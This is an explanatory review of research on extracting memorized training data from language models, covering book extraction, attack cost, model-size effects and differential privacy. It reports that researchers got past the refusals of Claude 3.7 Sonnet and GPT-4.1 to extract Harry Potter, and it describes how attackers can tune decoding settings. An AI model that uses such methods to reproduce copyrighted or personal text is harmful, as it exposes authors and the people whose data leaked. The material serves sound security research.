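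The search works well for memorized text because a likely passage must consist mostly of the model's top choices. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 must average about 0.87 per token (as a geometric mean). A token that isn't the first choice has a probability of at most one half, and ten such tokens would bring the passage's probability below 0.001, so it can contain at most nine. For the *Gatsby* sentence, the search found a total near-verbatim probability of at least 0.716, five times the probability of an exact match. For another passage, with a probability of about 0.01, the lower bound was 89% of an estimate from extensive sampling.

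The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia training passages that Cooper and colleagues extracted from OLMo 2 32B. The right-hand column counts passages with an extraction probability of at least 0.001.

| | Greedy decoding | Probability of at least 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

Allowing small differences from the original more than doubled the rate of exact copying under greedy decoding. Random sampling also more than doubled it, and the two together quadrupled it. On 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages, the rates stayed close to zero. Some of the near-verbatim copies differed from the original in trivial ways. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an extra space after a dash kept the probability of an exact copy below 0.001, while the probability of a near-verbatim copy was 0.777.

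Counting near-verbatim copies also raises the start of the budget curve for *The Da Vinci Code*, from 12.3% to 18.7% of the book at 100,000 queries per passage. At 3 × 10^21 queries, the near-verbatim figure is 51.5%, below the 68.5% for exact copies. Every exact copy also counts as near-verbatim, so the true near-verbatim share must be at least as high as the exact share. The near-verbatim figure is too low because the beam search misses many of the rarest passages, so that curve is useful only for realistic budgets.

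An attacker who can see the model's token probabilities could also use such a search to extract text. Cooper and colleagues report that the search returned some passages, covering 1.8% of the book word for word, that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. Such an attacker could therefore extract more than a budget curve computed for random sampling predicts.

### What extraction costs through a programming interface

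Most people reach commercial models through a programming interface, and the provider decides which settings they can change and which probabilities they can see. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) measure how hard it is to extract text through such an interface in bits, as cryptographers measure the strength of a key. An interface is (l, b)-inextractable for a protected set of texts if extracting any run of l tokens from them takes at least 2^b queries on average.

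For a single passage, b is −log₂(p_z), so a p_z of 0.162 corresponds to 2.6 bits and one of 0.002 to 9 bits. The b of a set is that of its most extractable passage, so it is zero if greedy decoding returns one passage, even if no others can be extracted. This suits a set of medical records, where a single leak is serious, but it doesn't measure how much of the set can be extracted. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the share of passages whose b is below a given value.

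They do not assume a fixed decoding rule, because some interfaces let users change it. If the true next token ranks r-th, at least r − 1 others are as probable, so its own probability cannot exceed 1/r. An attacker could approach this limit by allowing only the top r tokens and setting the temperature (which controls how random the choice is) high enough to make them almost equally likely. Multiplying over all positions gives an upper bound:

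p_z ≤ 1 / (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_l)

In the Pythia 12B passage that greedy decoding missed, 49 of the true tokens ranked first and one ranked second. The bound is therefore 1/2, against 0.162 under top-40 sampling, and an attacker would need two queries on average instead of six. Liu and colleagues intend the bound as a worst case and acknowledge that a real attacker would not know the ranks and so could not choose the best settings at each step.

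It is a worst case only for attacks that use the true preceding text. Liu and colleagues found that optimizing prompts for GPT-2 took hundreds of times more queries than using the original 50-token prefix and barely outperformed it. But GPT-2 is not a chat model, and the attack on ChatGPT worked far better than true prefixes did.

The decoding rule greatly affects how much an attacker can extract. For Llama 3.1 8B and about 900,000 overlapping passages of web text, top-40 sampling extracted no more than about 1.5% of the passages, even with 100,000 queries per passage. The remaining passages contain tokens that the model ranks below 40th, in one case as low as 126,122nd, which top-40 sampling never selects. A larger k lets an attacker reach some of these passages but makes others less likely, and Liu and colleagues found that no single setting was best at every query budget.

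The provider can also increase the number of queries an attacker needs. At 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion queries, 20% of passages in a collection of books were extractable from Llama 3.1 8B. The share was 0.4% for a version with instruction training and further training against copying, and limits on the interface reduced it to 0.03%.

Even when each passage takes many queries to extract, the overall risk can be noticeable if an attacker doesn't mind which passage appears. If a set contains M passages and each takes at least 2^b queries, the chance that one query returns any of them is at most M / 2^b. With a million passages at 32 bits each, this limit is about 1 in 4,300. The real chance may be much lower, because a single prompt is unlikely to be the best one for every passage.

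### Text that is cheap to produce without memorization

Liu and colleagues also found that some text from outside the training set was very easy to generate, both with GPT-2 after further training on Enron emails and with models they had not trained themselves. They conclude that a model can reproduce text word for word even if that text was not directly in its training data.

Some test emails may have had near copies in the training set, because the Enron emails were split at random and replies often quote the emails they answer. Cooper and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier reports of models completing text they had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues also found high probabilities for form emails and standard notices, whose wording is predictable, so a high probability alone is not evidence of memorization.

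Differential privacy, a common privacy technique, adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can change the model. Liu and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not by itself make extraction hard, because a passage that was likely when the model trained without the record can remain likely when it trains with it. In their tests on GPT-2, differential privacy reduced extraction, but a stricter guarantee did not reduce it by further orders of magnitude, especially for 10-token passages.

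### The prefixes, probabilities and passages it requires

Computing p_z requires the probability of every true token, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. Liu and colleagues list GPT-5 and Claude as providing no token probabilities, and GPT-4 and Gemini as providing them only for the 20 most probable tokens at each position. If a true token ranks below the top 20, p_z cannot be computed. Liu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments on open-weight models.

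The method also requires the true prefix, the actual opening of each passage. The budget curves for Enron emails and *The Da Vinci Code* therefore apply to someone who already has that text, such as a rights holder testing a model. They cannot be used to predict how much training data an attack like the one on ChatGPT would extract in total.

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion language model and an ordinary one on the same data, each with 1.1 billion parameters, and gave both the text before 3,000 email addresses. With 10,000 queries per address, the ordinary model had at least a 50% chance of producing the correct address in 213 cases, compared with 16 for the diffusion model. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that tests using only the preceding text underestimate the risk, because a diffusion model can also use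 the text that comes after a gap. When they split the same amount of context between the beginning and end of a passage, they extracted up to three times as many exact copies as with a prefix alone. With all the surrounding text, as in a document with the addresses blacked out, one diffusion model recovered 40.5% of email addresses. An ordinary model of similar size recovered 35.9% from prefixes alone, but it did better than the diffusion model when the attack also used the text after the gap to rank its guesses.

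Finally, the results cover only the passages tested, though a random sample can be used to estimate the rate for the whole collection it came from. For OLMo 2 32B, the near-verbatim rate of 2.57% across 10,000 passages has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 2.9% for Wikipedia passages. This estimate does not apply to code, books or web pages, and Hayes and colleagues likewise warn that their Enron rates may not represent the whole training set. Even a random sample can miss rare material. If one passage in a million contains a certain kind of personal data, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of including none.

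## Whole books from open-weight and production models, 2025 and 2026

A random sample of training text can give an accurate average memorization rate and still miss a book that a model has memorized in full. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues measured both the average and individual books in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers have used as training data. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages they drew at random from the collection, but nearly all of the first Harry Potter book.

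### What an average leaves out

The average comes from three samples of 40,000 passages, each made up of ten passages from each of 4,000 books. Prefixes and suffixes were the usual 50 tokens long, and a passage counted as extracted if its extraction probability was at least 0.1%.

Very different models could have the same average of 0.6%. If all 200,000 books were the same length, a model that had memorized 1,200 of them completely and nothing from the rest would score 0.6%, and so would a model that had memorized 0.6% of every book. With the first model, 1,200 authors could find their whole book, while with the second, no author would find more than about two pages of a 300-page book. Together, the samples also covered only 12,000 of the books, so any given book had a 94% chance of being left out.

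Cooper and colleagues measured extraction from a single book with a sliding window. They took the first 100 tokens of the book, computed the extraction probability of the last 50 of them (the suffix), then moved forward ten characters and repeated this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. Their measure, coverage, is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix with an extraction probability of 0.1% or more.

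Coverage is usually higher than the share of passages that succeed. At about four characters per token, each character lies in roughly 20 suffixes, and it counts as covered if any one of them succeeds. A coverage of 10% is therefore not directly comparable with an average of 0.6%.

The 0.1% threshold is high enough to exclude lucky guesses. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models. In one of these novels, every passage had a probability below 10^−15, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

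### The typical book and the extreme ones

The main experiment covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models, and took the equivalent of 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The researchers picked 100 books at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure academic titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

For most of the 200 books, coverage was below 2%, even with Llama 3.1 70B, which had the highest coverage on more books than any other model. Much of what the models reproduced from these books was the copyright notice. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, coverage was 0.43% with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.25% with Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books.

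The table gives the coverage of six books by five models of similar size, with 65 to 72 billion parameters.

| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8% | 36.4% | 96.3% | 12.0% | 58.2% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 67.3% | 71.2% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 30.6% |
| *Ulysses* | 1.6% | 10.1% | 76.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
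| *The Alchemist* | 11.9% | 10.8% | 49.1% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 1.5% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Meta trained all three Llama models on Books3, yet their coverage of *Ulysses* ranges from 1.6% to 76.1%, so a book's presence in the training data does not determine how much of it a model memorizes. The models also rank differently from book to book. Qwen 2.5 memorized more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 2 did, but less than half as much of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

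Results for one book do not carry over to others by the same author. With Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was 14.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% for his *The Water Dancer* and zero for his *The Beautiful Struggle*.

Popular books tended to have the highest coverage, probably because their text also appears elsewhere in the training data. The seven largest models all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear on many websites. A model can therefore reproduce part of a book without having been trained on the book itself.

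Coverage also depends on the minimum extraction probability required to count a passage. For *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B, it falls from 96.3% to 90.9% with a minimum of 1%, to 75.4% at 10%, and to 43.3% at 50%. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* takes its figure from an early version of the study, using the 50% threshold.

Low coverage with a 50-token prefix can greatly understate memorization. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Longer prefixes raised coverage only slightly for some other books, so the degree of understatement varies by book. The test also misses near-verbatim copies.

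The study cannot show how many of the books in Books3 a model has memorized completely. Only 100 of the 200 books were chosen at random, which is too few to measure how often something rare occurs. If 0.6% of all the books were completely memorized, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 55% of the time.

### One book from its opening words

Even when coverage is high, an attacker may not be able to extract a whole book. To recover a book in 50-token pieces, the attacker would need to already have half of it to use as prefixes. Some pieces would take about 1,000 attempts on average, and nothing in the outputs would show which attempt was correct.

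Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* continuously. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a few words from the book's first line and had it write 50 tokens at a time, using its own earlier output as context. They used beam search, which involves no random choices. Besides the opening words, they supplied only the chapter headings, which their program inserted because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter.

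The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a single-line paragraph.

This took one run once the researchers had found suitable settings, although many 50-token passages would have taken several random attempts each. Beam search avoids the unlucky choices that random sampling makes. The model could also use up to 3,000 tokens of preceding text, and extraction probabilities for this book approach 100% with longer prefixes. Estimates based on short prefixes can therefore greatly overstate the number of attempts needed to extract a heavily memorized book. Cooper and colleagues call the result an extreme case, unrepresentative of most of the other books they tested.

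### Four production models

Llama 3.1 70B in this experiment was a base model running on the researchers' own hardware. Companies add refusals and output filters to the models they sell, and customers usually cannot use beam search. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could still extract books from four such models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They tried thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. Eleven of the thirteen were under copyright in the United States.

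They first gave the model a short passage from the start of the book and checked whether it could complete the passage. If it could, they repeatedly asked it to continue until it refused, it indicated that the book had ended, or they reached the request limit. They supplied no other text from the book.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 declined to complete the opening of *Harry Potter*, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 completed it without any bypass.

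The measure of success is the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in order, in near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. Ahmed and colleagues computed it in four steps:

1. Find the runs of words that match the book exactly and come in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, and discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if they are separated by no more than ten words, and discard any result shorter than 100 words.
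4. Add up the matching words in the remaining blocks, and divide by the number of words in the book.

The total excludes words in the gaps between matching stretches of text. In one 150-word passage of *Frankenstein*, Claude's output differed from the book in a few places, so the passage added 141 words to the total. An isolated exact copy of 60 words would add nothing, and a passage the model generated twice would count only once.

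The 100-word minimum is stricter than the usual 50 tokens, since 100 words are about 130 to 140 tokens. A block of that length is very unlikely to match a novel by chance, so a match is evidence that the text was in the training data.

For the first Harry Potter book, the results were as follows.

| Model | Share recovered | Cost of continuation | Continuation requests | Longest block, in words |
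|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | 480 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | 171 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | 52 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | 31 | 821 |

The costs exclude the attempts to bypass safeguards, which Ahmed and colleagues describe as cheap. Their appendix gives slightly lower shares for the same runs: 92.3% for Claude, 74.0% for Gemini, 69.0% for Grok and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. By either set of figures, three of the four models could reproduce most of the book.

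### Most attempts recovered little

*Harry Potter* was an exception for every model but Claude. In 34 of the 45 combinations of book and model listed in the appendix, the model reproduced 10% of the book or less. The median was 2.0%, even though Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized most of the books. A random selection of books would probably have given a lower median.

Claude also reproduced nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are in the public domain in the United States. But it reproduced only 2.0% of *Beloved* and 0.1% of *Catch-22*. Gemini's second-highest result was 9.4%, for *The Great Gatsby*.

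As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had been trained. None of the models could complete its opening, so the attempt ended there. The models also failed to complete the opening of *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012, so failure at this stage does not show that a book is missing from the training data.

The published results are mostly from the researchers' best run for each model and book. They tried different settings for each model, and for Gemini they chose the settings that recovered the most of *Harry Potter*. Someone making a single attempt with untested settings should expect to recover less. Because the settings differed, Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the models. Claude's higher share does not show that it had memorized more than Gemini or Grok.

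The method can also understate how much a model has memorized, because each new passage depends on what the model has already written. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of correctly reproducing each 250-word stretch of *Harry Potter*, given the correct text before it. The book has about 330 such stretches, so the model would reproduce the whole book without a mistake less than 4% of the time. It might return to the original text after a mistake, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the output often matched part of the first chapter and then diverged from the book. The sliding-window test avoids this problem by supplying the correct preceding text for every passage.

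Someone without a copy of the book would also have trouble telling which parts of the output were genuine. About 97% of the words Claude generated for *Harry Potter* were in matching blocks, but only 40% were for *The Hobbit*. For *A Game of Thrones*, Grok generated 251,025 words, of which 3,749 were in matching blocks. The models' text outside these blocks often used the right characters and events, which makes invented passages hard to recognize.

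### Why a refusal is not evidence of absence

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% measures only how much it produced before that point. The rest of the book may or may not be in its weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also refused at first but later produced almost the whole book. If the researchers had stopped at its first refusal, they would have recorded zero. As with ChatGPT, safeguards can block a memorized text without removing it from the weights.

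In a further experiment, Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text from GPT-4.1 by giving it the first sentence of each chapter instead of only the opening of the book. They also found that GPT-4.1 could refuse a request at one time and answer the same request at another. In an informal test on the ChatGPT website, they extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not do reliably through the API.

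### What the cost per book measures

In the run on *Harry Potter*, Claude reproduced 76,001 words in matching blocks and Gemini reproduced 60,974. The cost per thousand recovered words was

Claude 3.7 Sonnet: $119.97 / 76.001 = $1.58

Gemini 2.5 Pro: $2.44 / 60.974 = $0.04

The difference is mostly due to the amount of text that the researchers sent to each model. Claude wrote about 245 tokens per response, and each new request included everything it had written so far. Over 480 requests, that adds up to

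245 × (1 + 2 + … + 480) ≈ 28 million tokens

Claude's run used 29 million input tokens to produce about 118,000 output tokens, while Gemini's used 207,589 input tokens. With the method used on Claude, the input grows with the square of the book's length, so a book twice as long would cost about four times as much. The price therefore depends on how the provider bills for text and how the researchers arranged their requests, and is a poor guide to how hard it is to extract text from a model.

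The $2.44 for Gemini also excludes the cost of searching for good settings. All of the Gemini runs on *Harry Potter* cost $171.26, or $2.81 per thousand words recovered in the best run. An attacker who already knew the settings could skip this search. But the settings that worked best for *Harry Potter* were not the best for every book, so each new title might require some searching.

Failed attempts can be as expensive as successful ones. The run with Claude on *Beloved* cost $189.20 and recovered only 1,957 words, at about $97 per thousand words. The researchers ran the continuation stage with Claude on twelve books in total, spending $1,283 and recovering 481,509 words, at $2.67 per thousand.

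These are the costs of extracting one book chosen by the attacker, who supplies its opening and spends the whole query budget on it. In the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, the researchers instead spent $200 and collected whatever training text the model produced. Because they had not chosen the strings in advance, they could use the number of different strings as a starting point for estimating the total an attacker could extract.

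The cost for *Harry Potter* cannot be scaled up in the same way. Running the method on all the books in Books3 at $120 each would cost about $24 million, but most of the 200,000 attempts would probably recover very little. This would also leave out other training data, such as web pages, code and private documents, and an attacker often lacks the opening of a private document to use as a prompt.

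Estimating how many books a model could reproduce would require a random sample. At the average of $107 per book for Claude, testing 100 randomly chosen books would cost about $10,700. If the model could reproduce 2% of all books in full, the sample would contain two of them on average, with a standard error of 1.4. The estimate would be very uncertain and would apply only to the model, method and collection of books tested.

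### The companies' responses and newer models

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. By November 29, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. On December 9, when the waiting period ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

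The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word for word* mentions a Carnegie Mellon University team that studied some of the same models using a different method, called RECAP, to reconstruct copyrighted text. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3.

The four models in the book study date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The percentages cannot be applied to the newer models, because the training data, the amount of repetition in it and the safeguards may have changed. Once a company withdraws one of the original four, nobody can repeat the tests on it. Anyone with the necessary hardware can still download Llama 3.1 70B and check the results for it.

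## How the estimates change with model size, 2022 to 2026

Results from one model can guide estimates for a larger one only if the effect of size is known. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues were the first to measure this effect systematically, using the prefix test. They compared the four GPT-Neo models (the largest is officially called GPT-J), which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile.

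A random sample of the Pile would contain very few heavily repeated passages, so "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" used a sample that favoured them. For each of several passage lengths up to 500 tokens, the sample included 1,000 passages from each repetition range, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861 copies, for a total of about 500,000 passages. The study prompted each model with all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and counted exact completions.

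Each tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages completed. The share also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies and of the prefix length. The GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on other data, showed no such growth with size on the same passages, so the increase was not just a result of larger models predicting text better.

The increase of 19 points per tenfold increase in model size applies only to a sample full of duplicates. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40% of those passages, so at that rate the trend would reach 100% at about two trillion parameters and could not continue. Size mattered much less in a random sample. With 950-token prefixes, GPT-J completed 7% of passages and the smallest GPT-Neo model 4%, although GPT-J is 48 times as large. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 completed 2%. Carlini and colleagues used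 these figures to estimate that GPT-J memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

Carlini and colleagues found the same trend with size in Meta's OPT models, but much less memorization overall. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of passages from the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile but was not identical to it, and its developers had removed duplicates. The researchers could not tell whether removing duplicates had reduced memorization or OPT had memorized different text.

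### Different strings in a billion tokens

To see how size affects an attacker without the training text, one can use the 2023 counts of different memorized 50-grams, which Nasr and colleagues made from a billion tokens of each model's output. If the count U grows as a power of the number of parameters N, two models from the same family give the exponent:

b = log(U₂ / U₁) / log(N₂ / N₁)

| Family | Parameters, in billions | 50-grams, smaller model | 50-grams, larger model | Exponent |
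|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 3 and 7 | 1,596,928 | 2,899,995 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA | 7 and 65 | 627,719 | 2,934,762 | 0.69 |
| OPT | 1.3 and 6.7 | 38,941 | 108,787 | 0.63 |
| Falcon | 7 and 40 | 101,585 | 199,520 | 0.39 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 and 6 | 365,479 | 591,475 | 0.31 |
| Pythia | 1.4 and 6.9 | 811,384 | 1,281,172 | 0.29 |

Doubling a model's size yields about 23% more different strings if the exponent is 0.3, and about 62% more if it is 0.7. In every model family, the number of different strings grew more slowly than model size.

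Each exponent comes from only two models and applies only to a billion tokens of output. With more output, the estimates might rise more steeply with model size, because larger models often repeat themselves less. LLaMA 65B produced about 0.37 different 50-grams for each memorized token, against 0.21 for LLaMA 7B, so it would probably keep producing new memorized strings for longer. The difference between the Pythia models is smaller but in the same direction, and there is none between the OPT models.

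### Why models of the same size differ

The gaps between model families are larger than most gaps within them. Mistral 7B yielded 13 times as many different strings as Falcon 7B. At the Falcon family's scaling exponent, a Falcon model would need more than 700 times as many parameters as Falcon 7B to match Mistral 7B.

How well the auxiliary corpus matches the training data may explain part of this. It doesn't explain the difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo, because Nasr and colleagues checked both families against the Pile itself. The two Pythia models in the table still yielded about 2.2 times as many strings as the GPT-Neo models of similar size, so something about the training must matter too.

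Nasr and colleagues conclude that longer training increases leakage. LLaMA 7B yielded almost six times as many strings as OPT 6.7B. By a common rule for matching data to model size, OPT's developers used too little training text and LLaMA's used more than necessary. However, longer training can mean more passes over the same text or more new text, and the two can have opposite effects on whether a model memorizes a given passage.

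### Repetition and the size of the training set

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested these effects by training their own models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times, choosing the number of copies for each text at random. This random assignment let them separate the effect of repetition from that of a passage being easy to predict.

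The 8-billion-parameter model memorized almost every type of text less well when the training set was five times as large but contained the same number of copies. The risk therefore depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the training data. Memorization also depended on when the inserted texts appeared. A 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end of training if they appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized more if they appeared only in the last quarter than if they appeared throughout.

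Commercial training sets are much larger. Wei and colleagues give 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, 30 times the size of their own largest training set. The larger size should protect a passage that appears only a few times from extraction. It probably protects famous text less, because a larger collection of web pages also contains more copies of that text.

The number of copies needed to make a text extractable varies between models of the same size. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added email addresses and phone numbers to fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times. They trained each model on the data three times, so a text with ten copies appeared 30 times in training. They then prompted each model with the text before each address or number. With ten copies, they recovered 88% of the addresses and numbers from Gemma 2 2B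 and 64% from Llama 3.2 1B, but almost none from Gemma 3 1B. With 50 copies, they recovered 62% from Gemma 3 1B.

Removing duplicates from the training data should reduce extraction, but estimates of the benefit range from a tenfold reduction to none. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey, cites a tenfold reduction in memorized output. Carlini and colleagues found that removing duplicates cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It did not help with passages that had more than 100 copies, perhaps because the procedure missed some of the copies.

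*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) compared two versions of Pythia 2.8B, one trained on the original dataset and one on a copy with near-duplicates removed, and detected no reduction in the extraction of personal data from the second. Removing near-duplicates shrank the dataset from about 300 billion to 207 billion tokens, but both versions trained on about 300 billion, so the second saw its data about 1.5 times. This repetition may have cancelled the benefit of removing duplicates. The test used only 500 documents, so it could also have missed a reduction of a few percentage points.

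### Capacity as a rough ceiling

A model with a fixed number of parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit with random data, which contains no general patterns to learn. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits.

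A model that has learned nothing gives each sequence a probability of 2^−704, and one that has memorized a sequence completely gives it a probability close to 1. For each sequence, therefore,

bits memorized = 704 + log₂(probability of the sequence)

Morris and colleagues added up these bits over all the sequences and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

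For a model the size of GPT-J, this gives

6 billion × 3.6 bits = 21.6 billion bits, or 2.7 gigabytes

The ceiling is rough because bits per parameter vary with the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits from synthetic facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, find 0.5 to 1, but they leave out partly memorized sequences by counting only those the model predicts at least 90% correctly. Across experiments, the ceiling for a six-billion-parameter model runs from 0.4 to 2.9 gigabytes. Even the highest figure could be too low, since training may not use the parameters as efficiently as possible. GPT-J is also 300 times as large as the largest model in the random-data experiment.

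The 1% of the Pile that GPT-J can reproduce amounts to about 8 gigabytes of text, three times the ceiling on the information the model can store. This is possible because the 1% counts every copy of a repeated passage, which has to be stored only once, and because ordinary text is partly predictable. If general knowledge of the language leaves one bit of uncertainty per character, memorizing a 200-character passage takes 200 bits, and the model could hold 108 million such passages, or about 22 gigabytes of text.

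The same capacity could also produce no extractable text. The Pile contains about 4 billion passages of 200 characters. If the model spread its 21.6 billion bits evenly over them, each would get about five bits. This would raise a passage's probability from 2^−200 to about 2^−195, which is still far too low for any attacker to extract it. The amount of extractable text therefore depends on whether the model concentrates its capacity on particular passages, and repetition is a major reason it does.

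Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. They found that when the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages that were not in it.

### What Google reports about its Gemma models

Google publishes memorization results for its open-weight Gemma models. *Gemma* (2024) describes a prefix test of the first version on 10,000 documents from each part of the training data. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a memorization rate that, even counting approximate copies, is well below the first version's rate for exact copies.

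In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters differ only marginally in how much they memorized, while the 1-billion-parameter model memorized less. If memorization had grown with model size at the 2023 exponents of 0.3 to 0.7, the 27-billion-parameter model would have memorized 1.8 to 3.8 times as much as the 4-billion-parameter one. So the 2023 exponents do not apply to every newer model family.

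The exact-match rate has also become less informative. Counting approximate copies as well as exact ones raised the total by about 50% for the first Gemma, but by a factor of about 24 for Gemma 3. Google found no personal information in the text that Gemma 3 had memorized. But a low rate in a test with one output per passage does not show how much an attacker could extract with thousands of queries.

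### Limiting memorization during training

Differential privacy puts an exact limit on the influence of any one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used differential privacy to train a 1-billion-parameter model at Google. At each training step, they capped the influence of every sequence and added random noise. Their guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10^−10, where smaller values mean stronger protection.

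Suppose a random phone number appears in one training sequence, and an attacker would have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it from a model trained without that sequence. Since e² is about 7.4, including the sequence can raise the chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion. This upper limit holds whatever prompts the attacker uses, and the extraction experiments cannot provide one.

Repetition weakens the guarantee because each copy counts as a separate record. For text in k sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). Sinha and colleagues note that their data could include the same document up to seven times, in which case the factor would be e^14, or about 1.2 million, and the chance of revealing the phone number could rise to about 0.12%. Liu and colleagues showed that the guarantee also does not protect text that is easy to predict anyway.

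In a prefix test on about a million training passages, Sinha and colleagues detected no memorization in VaultGemma, even when they counted approximate copies. They detected some in every other Gemma model.

This protection greatly reduced the model's performance. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B. Sinha and colleagues judged its overall performance similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The batch size and number of steps they report imply that training processed about 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of the dataset.

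The guarantee also does not cover data used in later fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, they recovered 46% of the email addresses and phone numbers that appeared 50 times. When they fine-tuned with differential privacy (ε = 5), they recovered none from any of their four models in 9,600 attempts. But Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on a test of logical relations between sentences fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing would give about 33%.

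### Size with data and repetition held fixed

When trained on the same data, repeated the same number of times, larger models generally memorize more, though not in proportion to their size. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter one at every level of repetition, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. Maricato tested Pythia models of different sizes on the same 500 documents, and the larger ones exposed personal data about more people. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports more memorization in a 3-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one trained under the same conditions.

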